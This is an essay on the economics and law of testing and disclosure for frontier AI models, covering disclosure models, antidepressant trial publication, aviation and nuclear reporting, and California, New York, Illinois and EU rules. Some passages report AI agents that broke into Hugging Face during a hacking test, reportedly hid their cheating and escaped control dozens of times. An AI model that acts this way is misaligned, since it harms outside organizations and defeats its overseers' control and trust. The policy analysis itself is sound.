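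A permit regime fixes part of the problem because the regulator, unlike a customer, can block a model's release when a required result is missing. But this applies only to tests the regulator thought to require. The developer can still skip other tests, and a permit regime gives it more reason to skip them because a bad result could lead the regulator to refuse the model.

### When it pays not to know

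In *Quality Testing and Disclosure*, Matthews and Postlewaite (1985) model sellers who can test their products for free, and find that these sellers will avoid testing only if the law makes them disclose the results. Without a disclosure duty, buyers suspect that a silent seller has tested the product and disliked the result, so the seller does better to test and publish. If disclosure is required, a law-abiding seller who is silent can't have tested, so buyers no longer take silence as a sign of a bad result.

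Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, add a cost of testing, which is higher for some firms than for others. Some firms then have an innocent reason not to test, and firms with bad results can hide among them. Suppose that risk is spread evenly from 0 to 100 and that half of all firms have tested. Buyers will put a silent firm's risk at about 59, and any firm that finds a higher risk will keep quiet. About 70.7% of the silent firms are then untested, with an average risk of 50, and the other 29.3% are hiding an average risk of 79.3:

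0.707 × 50 + 0.293 × 79.3 ≈ 58.6

Even if 90% of firms had tested, those with a risk above 76 would still keep quiet.

A duty to disclose stops firms from hiding bad test results, but it also leads fewer firms to test. Testing is less valuable to a firm that can't hide a bad result, and a firm that doesn't test no longer looks as if it is hiding one. Polinsky and Shavell conclude that either mandatory or voluntary disclosure can be better for society, depending on how much testing the duty discourages. Even under a duty, firms will probably test too little because they don't receive all the benefits. In a simple case where demand falls in a straight line as the price rises, a test is worth half as much to the firm as to society.

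Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, is more favorable to disclosure duties. In that model, sellers who may hide bad news investigate too much, and a duty to disclose corrects this. Bar-Gill and Porat (2017), in *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law*, show that this result depends on sellers knowing no more than buyers before the sellers investigate. In their example, a homeowner who strongly suspects that there is water under the foundations may not hire a surveyor if the report would have to be disclosed, hoping that buyers will assume the house is ordinary.

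Frontier developers may often suspect what a formal test would find, because their engineers have used the model internally for months. A duty to disclose test results without a duty to test could therefore discourage testing most when developers suspect a problem, which is when tests are most needed.

Bar-Gill and Porat also consider a duty to disclose only after the sale, which discourages investigation less. For AI, this would mean reporting a flaw after release, which is too late if the weights are public.

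None of this is a good argument for letting developers keep dangers secret. Voluntary disclosure can be better than mandatory disclosure in Polinsky and Shavell's model because firms test more and so report more good results, while hiding the bad ones. With catastrophic risks, the bad results matter most. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) argues that companies without a duty to keep records already have a reason to suppress evidence of danger, and that requiring records that outsiders can scrutinize would improve their conduct. Polinsky and Shavell also say that mandatory disclosure would be desirable if the government could perfectly control how much firms test.

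### Stopping while the results look good

An applicant can mislead a regulator even if it reports every result honestly. *Research and the Approval Process* (Henry and Ottaviani, 2019) models an applicant that gathers evidence gradually and in public, and chooses when to stop.

Suppose that approving a dangerous model does nine times as much harm as approving a safe one does good. A regulator that has to decide on the evidence it has will approve a model once it is 90% sure the model is safe. The regulator starts out 60% sure, and each test result moves that figure up or down. The applicant stops testing as soon as the figure reaches 90%, since another test could only hurt its chances. If testing were free and instant, the applicant would reach 90% two times out of three (60/90), although only 60% of such models are safe, and one in ten approved models would be dangerous.

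When a regulator raises its standard of evidence, some safe models never get approved, because the applicant pays for the tests, gains only from approval, and so gives up sooner after bad results. Henry and Ottaviani find that a regulator that can always ask for more evidence sets a higher standard than is in its own interest. If it commits in advance to a somewhat lower standard, applicants do more research and both sides benefit. The secret American standard of 2026 has the opposite effect, because a developer can't tell how much evidence will be enough.

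Henry and Ottaviani's results still hold if the applicant sees the evidence privately, provided it can prove what it found and the regulator knows how long the research lasted. This suggests that an AI regulator would need a log of every test the developer started, including the ones it abandoned.

They also find that when research is expensive enough, society can do better by letting the applicant decide when to seek a final decision. This is a weak argument against strict review of frontier models if the possible harm far exceeds the cost of tests and delays.

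### A test that the developer skips

The following example is invented. A test costs $10 million and has a 30% chance of finding a serious flaw in a new model. If the test finds the flaw, the developer has to delay the release to fix it and loses $200 million. The developer's expected cost is:

$10 million + 0.3 × $200 million = $70 million

If nobody fixes the flaw, it has a 10% chance of causing $5 billion of harm, an average of $500 million. The test has a 30% chance of preventing that harm, so it saves society $150 million on average. The developer would pay for only a fifth of the harm, so the test saves it $30 million on average. Since the test's costs total $70 million, society would gain $80 million from it, but the developer would lose $40 million and therefore skips it.

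A disclosure duty alone can make a developer more likely to skip testing. Suppose a test costs $10 million and has a 70% chance of a clean result, which would add $40 million in profit, or $28 million on average. A developer that may hide bad results will run the test. If it finds the flaw, it will release the model anyway, because it expects to pay $100 million in damages, less than the $200 million cost of a delay. If the law makes the developer report and fix the flaw, the expected cost of testing is $70 million, which includes $60 million for a 30% chance of delay. The expected benefit is only $58 million, which includes $30 million in avoided damages, so the developer won't test. The flawed model gets released with or without the duty, so the public is equally unsafe.

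Now suppose the developer has already found the flaw and is deciding whether to tell the regulator. Reporting costs $200 million. If it conceals the flaw, it has a 20% chance of getting caught. Leaving damages aside, reporting is less expensive only if the fine exceeds $1 billion, since 20% of $1 billion is $200 million. If the developer also counts the $100 million it expects to pay in damages, a fine above $500 million is enough. The FRONTIER Act's maximum penalty for a reporting violation is $1 million a day, which would take 500 days to reach that amount.

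Heavier penalties can reduce disclosure. Dye (2017), in *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure*, found that a seller who owes damages for hiding information may disclose less often when the damages or the chance of getting caught increases. A likely reason is that buyers pay a silent seller more when they expect compensation later. A fine paid to the government avoids this effect, but it still punishes only developers that know about a flaw, which gives them another reason not to look for one.

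### Remedies

The table applies five remedies to the original example, without the extra profit from a clean result. The new figures are also invented.

| Remedy | Assumed change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory test | The developer must run the test | It tests, and loses $40 million on average |
| Testing by outsiders | Somebody else runs the test | The test takes place even if the developer would have skipped it |
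| Protection for prompt reporting | A reported flaw costs $50 million in delay instead of $200 million | Testing costs $25 million and saves $30 million, so the developer tests |
| Whistleblower rewards | The chance of catching concealment rises from 20% to 50% | The fine needed, leaving damages aside, falls from $1 billion to $400 million, but the developer still doesn't test |
| Full liability | The developer pays for all the harm | Testing costs $70 million and saves $150 million, so the developer tests |

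A mandatory test is the most direct remedy, but the developer would prefer one that never finds anything, because it would cost only $10 million, $30 million less than the developer loses on a real test. *Expert Survey* (2025), on research priorities in AI reliability and security, notes that developers can have an incentive to understate a model's capabilities to meet regulatory standards. Required tests also leave gaps. Polinsky and Shavell mention that US bicycle makers must test their brakes for a 150-pound rider but not a heavier one.

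The effect of a safety requirement also depends on which company must meet it. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models one company that builds a general-purpose AI model and another that adapts it for a particular use. A weak safety requirement on the second company can make the final product less safe, probably because the first company leaves the safety work to the second.

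Outside testers don't lose $200 million when they find a flaw, so they have much less reason to avoid the places where flaws are likely. But they need access, and *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025) reports that the terms of service of many prominent AI tools forbid or discourage the work needed to find flaws, and that some researchers have been told to redact their findings. A permit law could make access for testers a condition of approval. The regulator should also choose the tests. *Test Design*, a theoretical paper on certification, finds that sellers who choose their own tests tend to favor simple pass/fail ones, which wouldn't show how close a model came to failing.

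Protecting developers who report risks promptly would encourage them to run tests that no regulator has thought of. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) describes a workshop where participants suggested safe harbors, which protect companies from some penalties when they report a risk early. In the example, waiving fines wouldn't be enough, because the developer mainly fears the delay. The regulator would have to reduce the cost of delay to below about $67 million, perhaps by reviewing the fix within days or allowing a release with the dangerous feature switched off. Aviation has long protected people who report their own mistakes. For AI, the protection should not cover harm from a flaw that the developer reports but doesn't fix, or developers could avoid penalties by reporting flaws instead of fixing them.

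Whistleblower rewards make concealment riskier, but an employee can't report the results of a test the company never ran. Used alone, the rewards might lead managers to run fewer tests and keep fewer records. They work better alongside mandatory tests, because an employee can then report that the company skipped or weakened one.

An advantage of liability is that the government doesn't need to know which tests to require. In the example, the developer would test if it had to pay at least 47% of the harm. But a company can't pay for a catastrophe that costs more than it owns. Liability can be strict, meaning a company pays for harm however careful it was, or based on negligence, meaning it pays only if it was careless. Polinsky and Shavell find that negligence leaves the disclosure problem essentially unchanged, because companies that take the required care never have to pay.

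A combination of policies is probably best. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2023) found that neither regulatory approval nor mandatory testing was enough alone, and recommended combining mandatory testing with liability when tests are cheap. The 2026 version instead recommends that a regulator first decide whether to allow immediate release or require a limited trial, then use the trial's results to decide whether to release or withdraw the model. This achieves the best possible outcome in the paper's model. In practice, the trial itself must be safe, but OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test.

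### More reports to the regulator, fewer to the public

A permit can make a developer tell the regulator more and the public less. The developer has to submit its test results to get approval, but publishing them could help competitors, attackers and people who want to sue. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) notes that developers may be reluctant to disclose stress tests that reveal weak safeguards. It also warns that a company might speed up its AI research if it learns how much computing power a rival devotes to its own.

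If buyers believe that the regulator has blocked the most dangerous models, approval also gives them less reason to assume the worst about a model whose developer publishes little. The developer then gains less by publishing, while the risks of lawsuits and of helping competitors stay the same. It can advertise the approval and leave out how narrowly the model passed. Drug companies similarly published favorable antidepressant trials more often than unfavorable ones, although the FDA had seen both.

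A permit could also make some developers more willing to publish. They may now keep a finding from the public because they don't want officials to notice it, and that reason disappears once officials have the finding anyway. But their other reasons for withholding findings remain, so a permit regime with no rules on publication would probably leave the public with less information.

Lawmakers could make publication a condition of approval, with different versions for different readers. The workshop participants favored sharing general findings widely and giving the details only to trusted technical bodies. The regulator would have to compare the public version with the full one, because a developer that writes its own summary can choose the most favorable results, as Milgrom's seller does.

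## What drug, aviation and nuclear licensing did to disclosure

For decades, American drug companies had to show the FDA all the main trials behind an application but could choose which ones to show doctors. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) measured how much the two sets of results differed. The study is probably the best evidence of what happens to public information when a permit regime requires companies to inform only the regulator.

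### What the FDA knew about antidepressants

Before a trial starts, a drug company must give the FDA a plan that names the main outcome and the method of analysis. Afterward it must analyze the results by that method, report them, and hand over the raw data, which FDA statisticians check. The company therefore can't hide a failed trial from the agency or switch to an outcome that looks better.

Turner and colleagues used the FDA's reviews as a complete record of the trials of 12 antidepressants approved between 1987 and 2004. The reviews of the four newest drugs were on the FDA's website, and the rest came from freedom-of-information requests. The reviews covered 74 trials with 12,564 patients. For each trial, the researchers searched for a journal article, and if they found none, they asked the manufacturer. They compared each article's most prominent result with the FDA's judgment of the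 same trial.

| FDA's judgment of the trial | Published in agreement with the FDA | Published as positive, contrary to the FDA | Not published | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 37 | 0 | 1 | 38 |
| Questionable | 0 | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Negative | 3 | 5 | 16 | 24 |

Of the 51 articles, 48 (94%) reported a success, while the FDA judged 38 of the 74 trials (51%) successful. Eleven articles presented a trial as positive against the FDA's judgment. In each of those trials, the drug had failed on the main outcome. Nine of the articles left out that result, and the other two gave more prominence to a more favorable one.

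The articles also made the drugs look more effective than they were. The researchers calculated an effect size, the difference between the drug and a placebo divided by how much patients' results varied. It was 0.31 in the FDA's data and 0.41 in the journals, about a third higher. The drugs did beat the placebo overall, but by less than the articles led doctors to believe.

Turner and colleagues could not tell whether companies had withheld the missing trials or journals had rejected them. But rejection by journals doesn't explain the nine articles without the main result. Some of the FDA's reviews were public, but this didn't help much because doctors mostly read journals.

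*Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022), a follow-up study, covered 30 trials of four antidepressants approved between 2008 and 2013. Journals had accurately reported all 15 positive trials and 7 of the 15 unsuccessful ones (47%). The comparable figure for unsuccessful trials of the older drugs was 11%, by the follow-up's slightly different count. Of the eight remaining trials of the newer drugs, six were unpublished, five of them on vilazodone. The other two appeared together in one article, which reached a positive result by using a different method to account for patients who dropped out.

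The exaggeration of the effect size fell from 0.10 to 0.05, and it disappeared in the analysis limited to doses that the FDA had clearly approved. The sample has only four drugs, so one company's habits can change these figures a lot, but the improvement in reporting failed trials is large.

### Laws that require publication

The rules had changed in the meantime. In 2004 an international committee of medical journal editors announced that its journals would publish only trials that had been publicly registered before they began. The next year, registrations rose by 73% in five months. A 2007 US law then required companies and researchers to register most drug trials beyond the earliest phase and to post the results on ClinicalTrials.gov, a public website, usually within a year of completion. In the follow-up, Turner and colleagues credit such rules with much of the improvement, but note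 that lawsuits and bad publicity about antidepressants might have had a similar effect.

Many researchers and companies don't comply with the 2007 law. *Compliance with legal requirement to report clinical trial results on ClinicalTrials.gov* (DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, 2020) checked 4,209 trials whose results were due and found that only 41% had met the one-year deadline and 64% had reported at all. Companies complied more often than universities and other nonprofit sponsors. In 2026 the FDA found that 29.6% of the trials very likely to be covered by the law still had no results on ClinicalTrials.gov, and sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers. Europe has a similar rule, and *Compliance with requirement to report results on the EU Clinical Trials Register* (Goldacre, DeVito and colleagues, 2018) found results for only about half of the 7,274 trials that were due to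 report.

The FDA can fine violators up to $10,000 a day, but RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, reports that the agency had imposed no fines in the previous five years. *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn't* (Wicks and Clissold, 2026) counts 232 preliminary warnings since 2013 and eight formal notices since 2021. When Universities Allied for Essential Medicines, a student-founded group, petitioned the FDA to start imposing fines, the agency refused but agreed to publish its preliminary warnings, according to Citeline's *Clinical Trial Reporting*.

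Companies give the FDA complete results because they can't sell the drug otherwise. They are much less careful about posting results on a public website when the only penalty is a daily fine that nobody collects. The FRONTIER Act sets the same fine for missing disclosure statements. The poor record of such fines is a good reason to make publication a condition of approval.

Safety results also seem to reach the public less often than results on whether a drug works. RAPS describes a study of trials that companies had to run, or had agreed to run, after a drug's approval. The study found that 94% of the completed efficacy trials had published results, compared with 75% of the completed safety trials.

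The European Medicines Agency publishes the evidence itself. Under a policy that took effect in 2015, it releases the clinical reports that companies submit, including those for drugs it turned down. Companies may propose cuts to protect trade secrets, but the agency decides. Two companies sued to keep their reports confidential, and the EU's highest court ruled against them in 2020. But the policy depends on having enough staff. The agency largely stopped publishing in 2018, when Brexit forced it to move from London to Amsterdam, and did not resume until 2023.

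### Rejection letters

When the FDA decides not to approve a drug, it sends the company a "complete response letter" explaining why. Until 2025 it usually kept these letters secret unless it later approved the drug. Its own rules barred it from disclosing even that an application existed (Jungman, 2025). European officials, by contrast, must publish their reasons for refusing a drug, according to Clinical Informatics News' *The Confidential Reasons Drugs Are Rejected by the FDA* (2015).

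Americans therefore had to rely on the company's account. FDA staff compared 61 letters from 2008 to 2013 with the companies' press releases. According to The Pharma Letter's *BMJ study shows pharma companies routinely fail to publicly acknowledge reason* (2015), the companies issued no press release for 18% of the letters, and the releases, which are too short to mention everything, matched only 14% of the FDA's reasons. Seven of the letters cited high death rates among patients, but AJMC, a managed-care journal, reports that only one press release mentioned deaths.

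*Contents of US Food and Drug Administration Refuse-to-File Letters* (Chahal, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2021) examines letters in which the FDA declined to review an incomplete application. Companies disclosed 16 of 103 such letters and 35 of the 644 reasons in them. Companies with shares traded in the United States disclosed a third of their letters, while private companies disclosed 1 of 35. This suggests that duties to investors prompted more disclosure than any sense of duty to patients, and that an AI developer that stays private would have less reason to announce a refusal.

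In July 2025 the FDA published more than 200 old rejection letters, and in September it released 89 more and promised to publish new ones promptly. Analysts interviewed for BioSpace's *FDA's CRL transparency policy is boosting biopharma accountability* said that companies had since become more forthcoming. Disc Medicine, for example, published its letter when it announced that the FDA had rejected its drug. Debevoise's *FDA's Real-Time Release of Complete Response Letters ("CRLs")* (2026), written for companies by a law firm, warned that investors could now compare a company's statements with the letter and sue over differences. Nobody seems to have measured the change, but economic theory predicts it, because a company gains little by hiding what the regulator is about to publish.

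Fierce Biotech reports that the FDA suspended the new policy in April 2026, after an unnamed company petitioned for more involvement in what the agency releases, and that it resumed in July, publishing 14 letters. By November the agency appeared to have stopped again (Liu, 2026, *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures*). The FDA's commissioner had asked Congress in April to authorize publication explicitly. For AI, Congress could avoid this dispute by writing the duty to publish refusals into the permit law.

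### What a company may claim before approval

The FDA also limits what companies say about a drug it has not yet approved. A company may not promote the drug as safe or effective for the use it is still studying, but it may publish its results in a journal, present them at a conference and tell investors about them. The line between promotion and science is often unclear, and the agency sometimes objects to statements on a company's website or in an executive's interview.

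A similar rule for AI would stop a developer from advertising a model as safe while the regulator was still reviewing it. The developer could still publish a system card with its test results. But lawmakers would have to word the rule narrowly. A rule covering every public statement about an unapproved model's abilities would have prevented Anthropic from warning people in April 2026 that Mythos was unusually good at hacking. Courts might also strike down a broad rule, because the First Amendment gives truthful advertising some protection.

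### Reporting mistakes in aviation

In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Dulles Airport near Washington flew into a mountaintop, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline had warned its own pilots but had no way to warn pilots at other airlines, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026).

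The Aviation Safety Reporting System began in April 1976 to fill that gap. Pilots, controllers, mechanics and others can use it to report mistakes and hazards. The FAA pays for the system, but NASA runs it and removes anything that could identify the reporter. According to *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, from the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA), the FAA chose this arrangement because it expected people not to trust a system run by the agency that punishes them.

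Under the rule on the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program*, the agency will not use a report to punish anyone, unless the report concerns an accident or a crime. If the FAA learns of a violation another way, it can still record it, but it waives the penalty if the person sent NASA a report within ten days. The waiver doesn't apply to deliberate violations, or to people with another violation in the previous five years.

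People have sent in more than 2.3 million reports, and now usually send over 10,000 a month. NASA has issued more than 8,150 safety alerts, roughly one for every 280 reports. It says the reports contributed to several changes in how airlines fly, including the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which bans unnecessary conversation and other distractions during critical parts of a flight. This is NASA's account of its own program, and NASA admits that nobody can count the accidents the program prevented. The number of reports doesn't prove much about safety either, since it also depends on how many people fly and how willing they are to report. But it does show that many people will report their own mistakes when they trust whoever receives the reports.

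AI developers could use something similar. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have all got into other organizations' systems during tests, and an early warning from one company might have helped the others. An independent body could collect such reports from employees, and the law could override any confidentiality agreement that forbids them. Anonymity would be harder to protect because there are so few frontier developers that readers could often guess which company a report came from. The body might have to combine several incidents before describing them. The aviation rules also exclude accidents, so under similar rules the break-in at Hugging Face would have needed a separate, mandatory report.

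Aircraft approval is much less open, because most of the technical evidence is a trade secret. The approval process can also give a manufacturer a reason to mislead the regulator. Boeing added software to its 737 MAX that could push the plane's nose down without the pilot's command. In a 2021 settlement with prosecutors, the company admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA officials who decide how much training pilots need. More training would have made the plane more expensive for airlines to adopt. The FAA left the software out of its training report, and pilots' manuals did not mention it. Two 737 MAX crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people.

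### Nuclear dockets

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission handles reactor licenses much more openly. It keeps a public online file, called a docket, that contains the application, the commission's questions, the company's answers and the commission's safety evaluation. People whose interests a license could affect may request a hearing, but they must identify a specific problem with the application and support their claim.

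A company that wants to keep a trade secret out of the docket has to justify this in a sworn statement and usually supplies a redacted version for the public. Plans for guarding a plant are kept from the public. Opponents who take part in a hearing can often see trade secrets if they agree to keep them confidential, and can sometimes see security information after a background check.

Outsiders have found important problems this way. In 1972 and 1973, the commission's predecessor held hearings on whether emergency systems could cool a reactor that had lost its water. The Union of Concerned Scientists and other critics questioned officials and manufacturers for months. The hearings and leaked documents revealed that some government experts doubted the systems would work. Officials then tightened the rules, for instance by lowering the temperature limit for the metal around the fuel in an accident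 from 2,300 to 2,200 degrees Fahrenheit.

Secrecy for security reasons can also hide safety problems. In 2004 the commission stopped publishing documents about a plant in Erwin, Tennessee, that makes fuel for the navy's reactors. In March 2006 about 35 liters of highly enriched uranium solution leaked there, which could have started a nuclear chain reaction if enough of it had collected in one place. The public found out more than a year later, from the commission's annual report to Congress. These are individual cases, and nobody has compared nuclear records with companies' public statements as systematically as Turner and colleagues did for antidepressants.

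### What would work for AI

Drug-style deadlines are too slow for AI. The 2007 law gives researchers a year to post their results, and DeVito and colleagues found a median delay of 424 days. By then, most users of an AI model may have moved on to a newer one. An AI regulator should therefore publish the main results when it announces its decision.

Registering tests in advance would also have to work differently for AI. A drug trial involves hundreds of patients and many doctors, so it is hard to conceal. One engineer can test a model overnight, and a developer may run thousands of tests on versions that change every week, too many to register by hand. If all its tests were logged automatically, the developer would need to register in advance only those that count toward approval, including how hard the testers will try to bring out dangerous abilities. Without this registration, it could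 choose the most flattering measure afterward, as the companies behind the 11 misleading antidepressant articles did.

The biggest difference is that some AI test results, unlike those of an antidepressant trial, could help people cause harm. The nuclear approach fits this problem better than the European policy on drugs. The public would see which dangers the regulator tested for, how the model performed and why the regulator approved or refused it. Outside experts with clearance could check the rest. The leak in Tennessee is a good reason to have someone other than the developer and the regulator review what they keep secret.

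Nuclear-style hearings on each model would take too long, since a contested reactor license can take years. But the hearings on emergency cooling concerned a general rule for a whole class of reactors. An AI regulator could hold public hearings on its testing standards, perhaps once a year, and then apply those standards to each new model without another hearing. Critics could then challenge a weak test before developers used it to get a model approved.

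## What AI developers publish under reporting laws

California has required the largest AI developers to publish safety information since January 2026. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws, and the European Union has its own. Under these laws, developers must publish some documents and file others, but they don't need a permit or any other approval to release a model.

The laws are still the best available evidence on mandatory disclosure, because they apply to the same companies and dangers as a permit regime for frontier models would. They also show what developers disclose when no approval depends on their test results. A developer that withholds something under these laws must have a reason other than fear of losing an approval, such as protecting a trade secret or avoiding a lawsuit.

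### What SB 53 requires

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Mondaq's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements For Developers* lists ten subjects the framework must cover, including how the company decides whether a model could cause a catastrophe, uses outside testers, protects unreleased weights and manages the risks of using its models internally. The company must review the framework every year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days.

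California doesn't set a minimum standard for the framework. According to a California State Assembly analysis, developers only have to describe whether and how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. In principle, a company could comply with the law by publishing a framework that commits it to very little.

A large developer must also publish a report on each new model by the day of its release. The report summarizes the company's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and the role of outside evaluators. A system card can serve as this report. Developers below the law's revenue threshold have to publish only basic facts, such as the model's languages and intended uses.

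Developers may redact these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as they safely can, and keep the full text for five years. California doesn't require them to submit the full text, though the federal FRONTIER Act would. State officials may therefore see no more of a redacted passage than the public does, unless they investigate.

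Some information goes only to officials. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) explains that large developers send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from internal use, normally every three months. All frontier developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. The law, as published on Counsel Stack, requires the report to give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened and whether it involved internal use.

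The public can't request these reports because the bill exempts them from the state's public records law, according to the text published by the law firm Sidley. Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025) notes that the office will publish anonymized information once a year. The first publication isn't due until 2027, so there is no official count of incidents yet.

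The penalty for a violation is at most $1 million. The stricter bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024 would have capped penalties at 10% of the cost of a model's computing power for a first violation and 30% for later ones, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. For a model that cost $100 million in computing power, those caps would have been $10 million and $30 million.

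### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The governor rewrote much of it to match California's law. *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California* (Phillips-Robins and Singer, 2026) describes the remaining differences as minor but meaningful. Two of them, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*, are that developers must report incidents within 72 hours and that a new office in the Department of Financial Services can write further rules. New York could therefore ask for more detailed reports without new legislation.

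Illinois's July 2026 law is the first to require annual third-party audits of large frontier developers, according to Mondaq. Tam's *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements* dates the first audits to 2028 and calls them compliance audits. Such an audit can find that a company broke its own rules, but a company with weak rules could pass easily.

The states don't automatically see one another's confidential reports. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, suggests that the states share them through a platform that financial regulators already have. Narayan's main concern is models that companies run internally, sometimes with fewer safeguards than their public products.

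The EU relies more on officials and less on the public. Under its AI Act, developers of general-purpose models must publish a summary of their training data. In July 2025, independent experts finished a code of practice for models that may pose systemic risks. Developers can follow it to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

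Developers that follow this chapter send the European Commission's AI Office their safety framework and a detailed report on each model. They report serious incidents within two to 15 days, depending on the type of harm. They must publish summaries of the framework and reports only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. Since August 2026, the Commission has had the power to fine developers and demand that they withdraw a model, but it doesn't approve models in advance.

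| | What the public gets | What only officials get | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| California (January 2026) | Safety framework; report on each new model | Incidents within 15 days; risks of internal use | None required |
| New York (January 2027) | Much the same as in California | Incidents within 72 hours; risks of internal use | None required |
| Illinois (audits from 2028) | Much the same as in California | Incident reports | Annual audit |
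| EU (enforcement from August 2026) | Summary of training data; other summaries where necessary | Full framework and model reports; incidents within 2 to 15 days | Outside evaluators, with exceptions, under the code |

A developer that sells in both California and the EU can write one framework for both. According to an OpenAI page archived by ConductAtlas (2026), the company's Frontier Governance Framework explains how its practices fit California's law and the EU code. With a shared framework, Californians can read a document that Europeans might otherwise have seen only in summary.

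### Two frameworks and three alleged violations

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all had safety frameworks before any law required one. SB 53 made such frameworks mandatory and, more importantly, made companies liable for breaking their own rules. In findings reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the legislature justified this by stating that not all developers were reporting consistently or in enough detail.

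Some companies responded by writing a second framework. Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 in December 2025 and kept its older Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document. OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026 and kept its older Preparedness Framework. Having two documents lets a company put its most ambitious promises in the one it considers voluntary, and makes it harder for outsiders to tell which promises the state can enforce.

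The Midas Project, a watchdog group, made the first public accusation under the law in February 2026, when it said that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, without safeguards that the Preparedness Framework required for a model with high hacking ability. Nolan (2026) reported that the case could become the first test of SB 53. OpenAI replied that the extra safeguards were necessary only if a model could also work independently for long periods, and that it believed this one could not. According to Fortune (2026), the company conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify its intent in the model's safety report.

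A framework doesn't constrain a developer much if the developer can wait until the day it releases a model to say what the framework means. But OpenAI may well have left its framework ambiguous in good faith, since it wrote the framework before breaking it could lead to a fine.

The later accusations concern missing risk levels. OpenAI's May 2026 framework provides for a risk level from one to three in each of four categories: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. *OpenAI, acuzată că a încălcat de mai multe ori legea AI*, from the Romanian outlet Capital, reports that the Midas Project found no such levels in the system cards for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI denies breaking the law. It evaluated these models under the Preparedness Framework, which it describes as the basis of its approach to the most serious risks.

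The Midas Project objects that the Preparedness Framework has no separate assessment for loss of control. If the group is right, this is a serious gap, because loss of control led to the July break-in at Hugging Face. The system cards could describe Astra's hacking ability in detail and still omit the company's official rating of the risk that Astra escapes.

Critics also asked whether the research model behind the break-in had already crossed OpenAI's highest threshold for hacking. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, an advocacy group, told Fortune (2026) that it looked "awfully like" the model had. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards at that level before development can continue. Because the model was internal, OpenAI did not have to publish a report on it, and outsiders had only the company's account of the accident.

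No fine under SB 53 has been reported for any of this. The law has still made a difference, because the Midas Project could compare OpenAI's conduct with a document the company was legally required to follow. Before 2026, breaking a promise of this kind mainly put the company's reputation at risk.

### Incidents that nobody had to report

SB 53 defines reportable incidents narrowly. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model counts only if it leads to death or injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, but the law defines such a risk about as narrowly as the FRONTIER Act does. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports that supporters of stricter rules want a lower reporting threshold so that the law covers incidents like the Hugging Face break-in.

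Like the FRONTIER Act, SB 53 covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer, even if no one is injured. It excludes deception in tests designed to bring it out. OpenAI's agents reportedly tried to hide their cheating, so the break-in might qualify. OpenAI could answer that the agents were being tested, and a company that wanted to stay silent could probably have found a lawyer to support that reading, although the test was of hacking, not deception.

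OpenAI told the public anyway, and a month later it asked California for a stricter law. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* quotes the company's proposal that developers monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could get past another organization's security and expose its confidential information. This would cover the kind of incident that SB 53 mostly leaves out, though an expert interviewed by Fortune (2026) thought that preventing a catastrophe might be only part of OpenAI's motive.

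On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the break-in. According to the complaint, OpenAI had told Bonta's office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* cautions that OpenAI reported these cases itself and that they are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. The attorney general's investigation produced this figure, which became public through the lawsuit rather than through the state's reporting law.

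In the complaint, California Attorney General Rob Bonta also accuses OpenAI of withholding the details. He says the company answered subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*. OpenAI replied that it had published a detailed technical report and a separate independent report, and that the suit singles it out for a problem every major developer has found. TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* notes that Bonta was also examining Anthropic in September.

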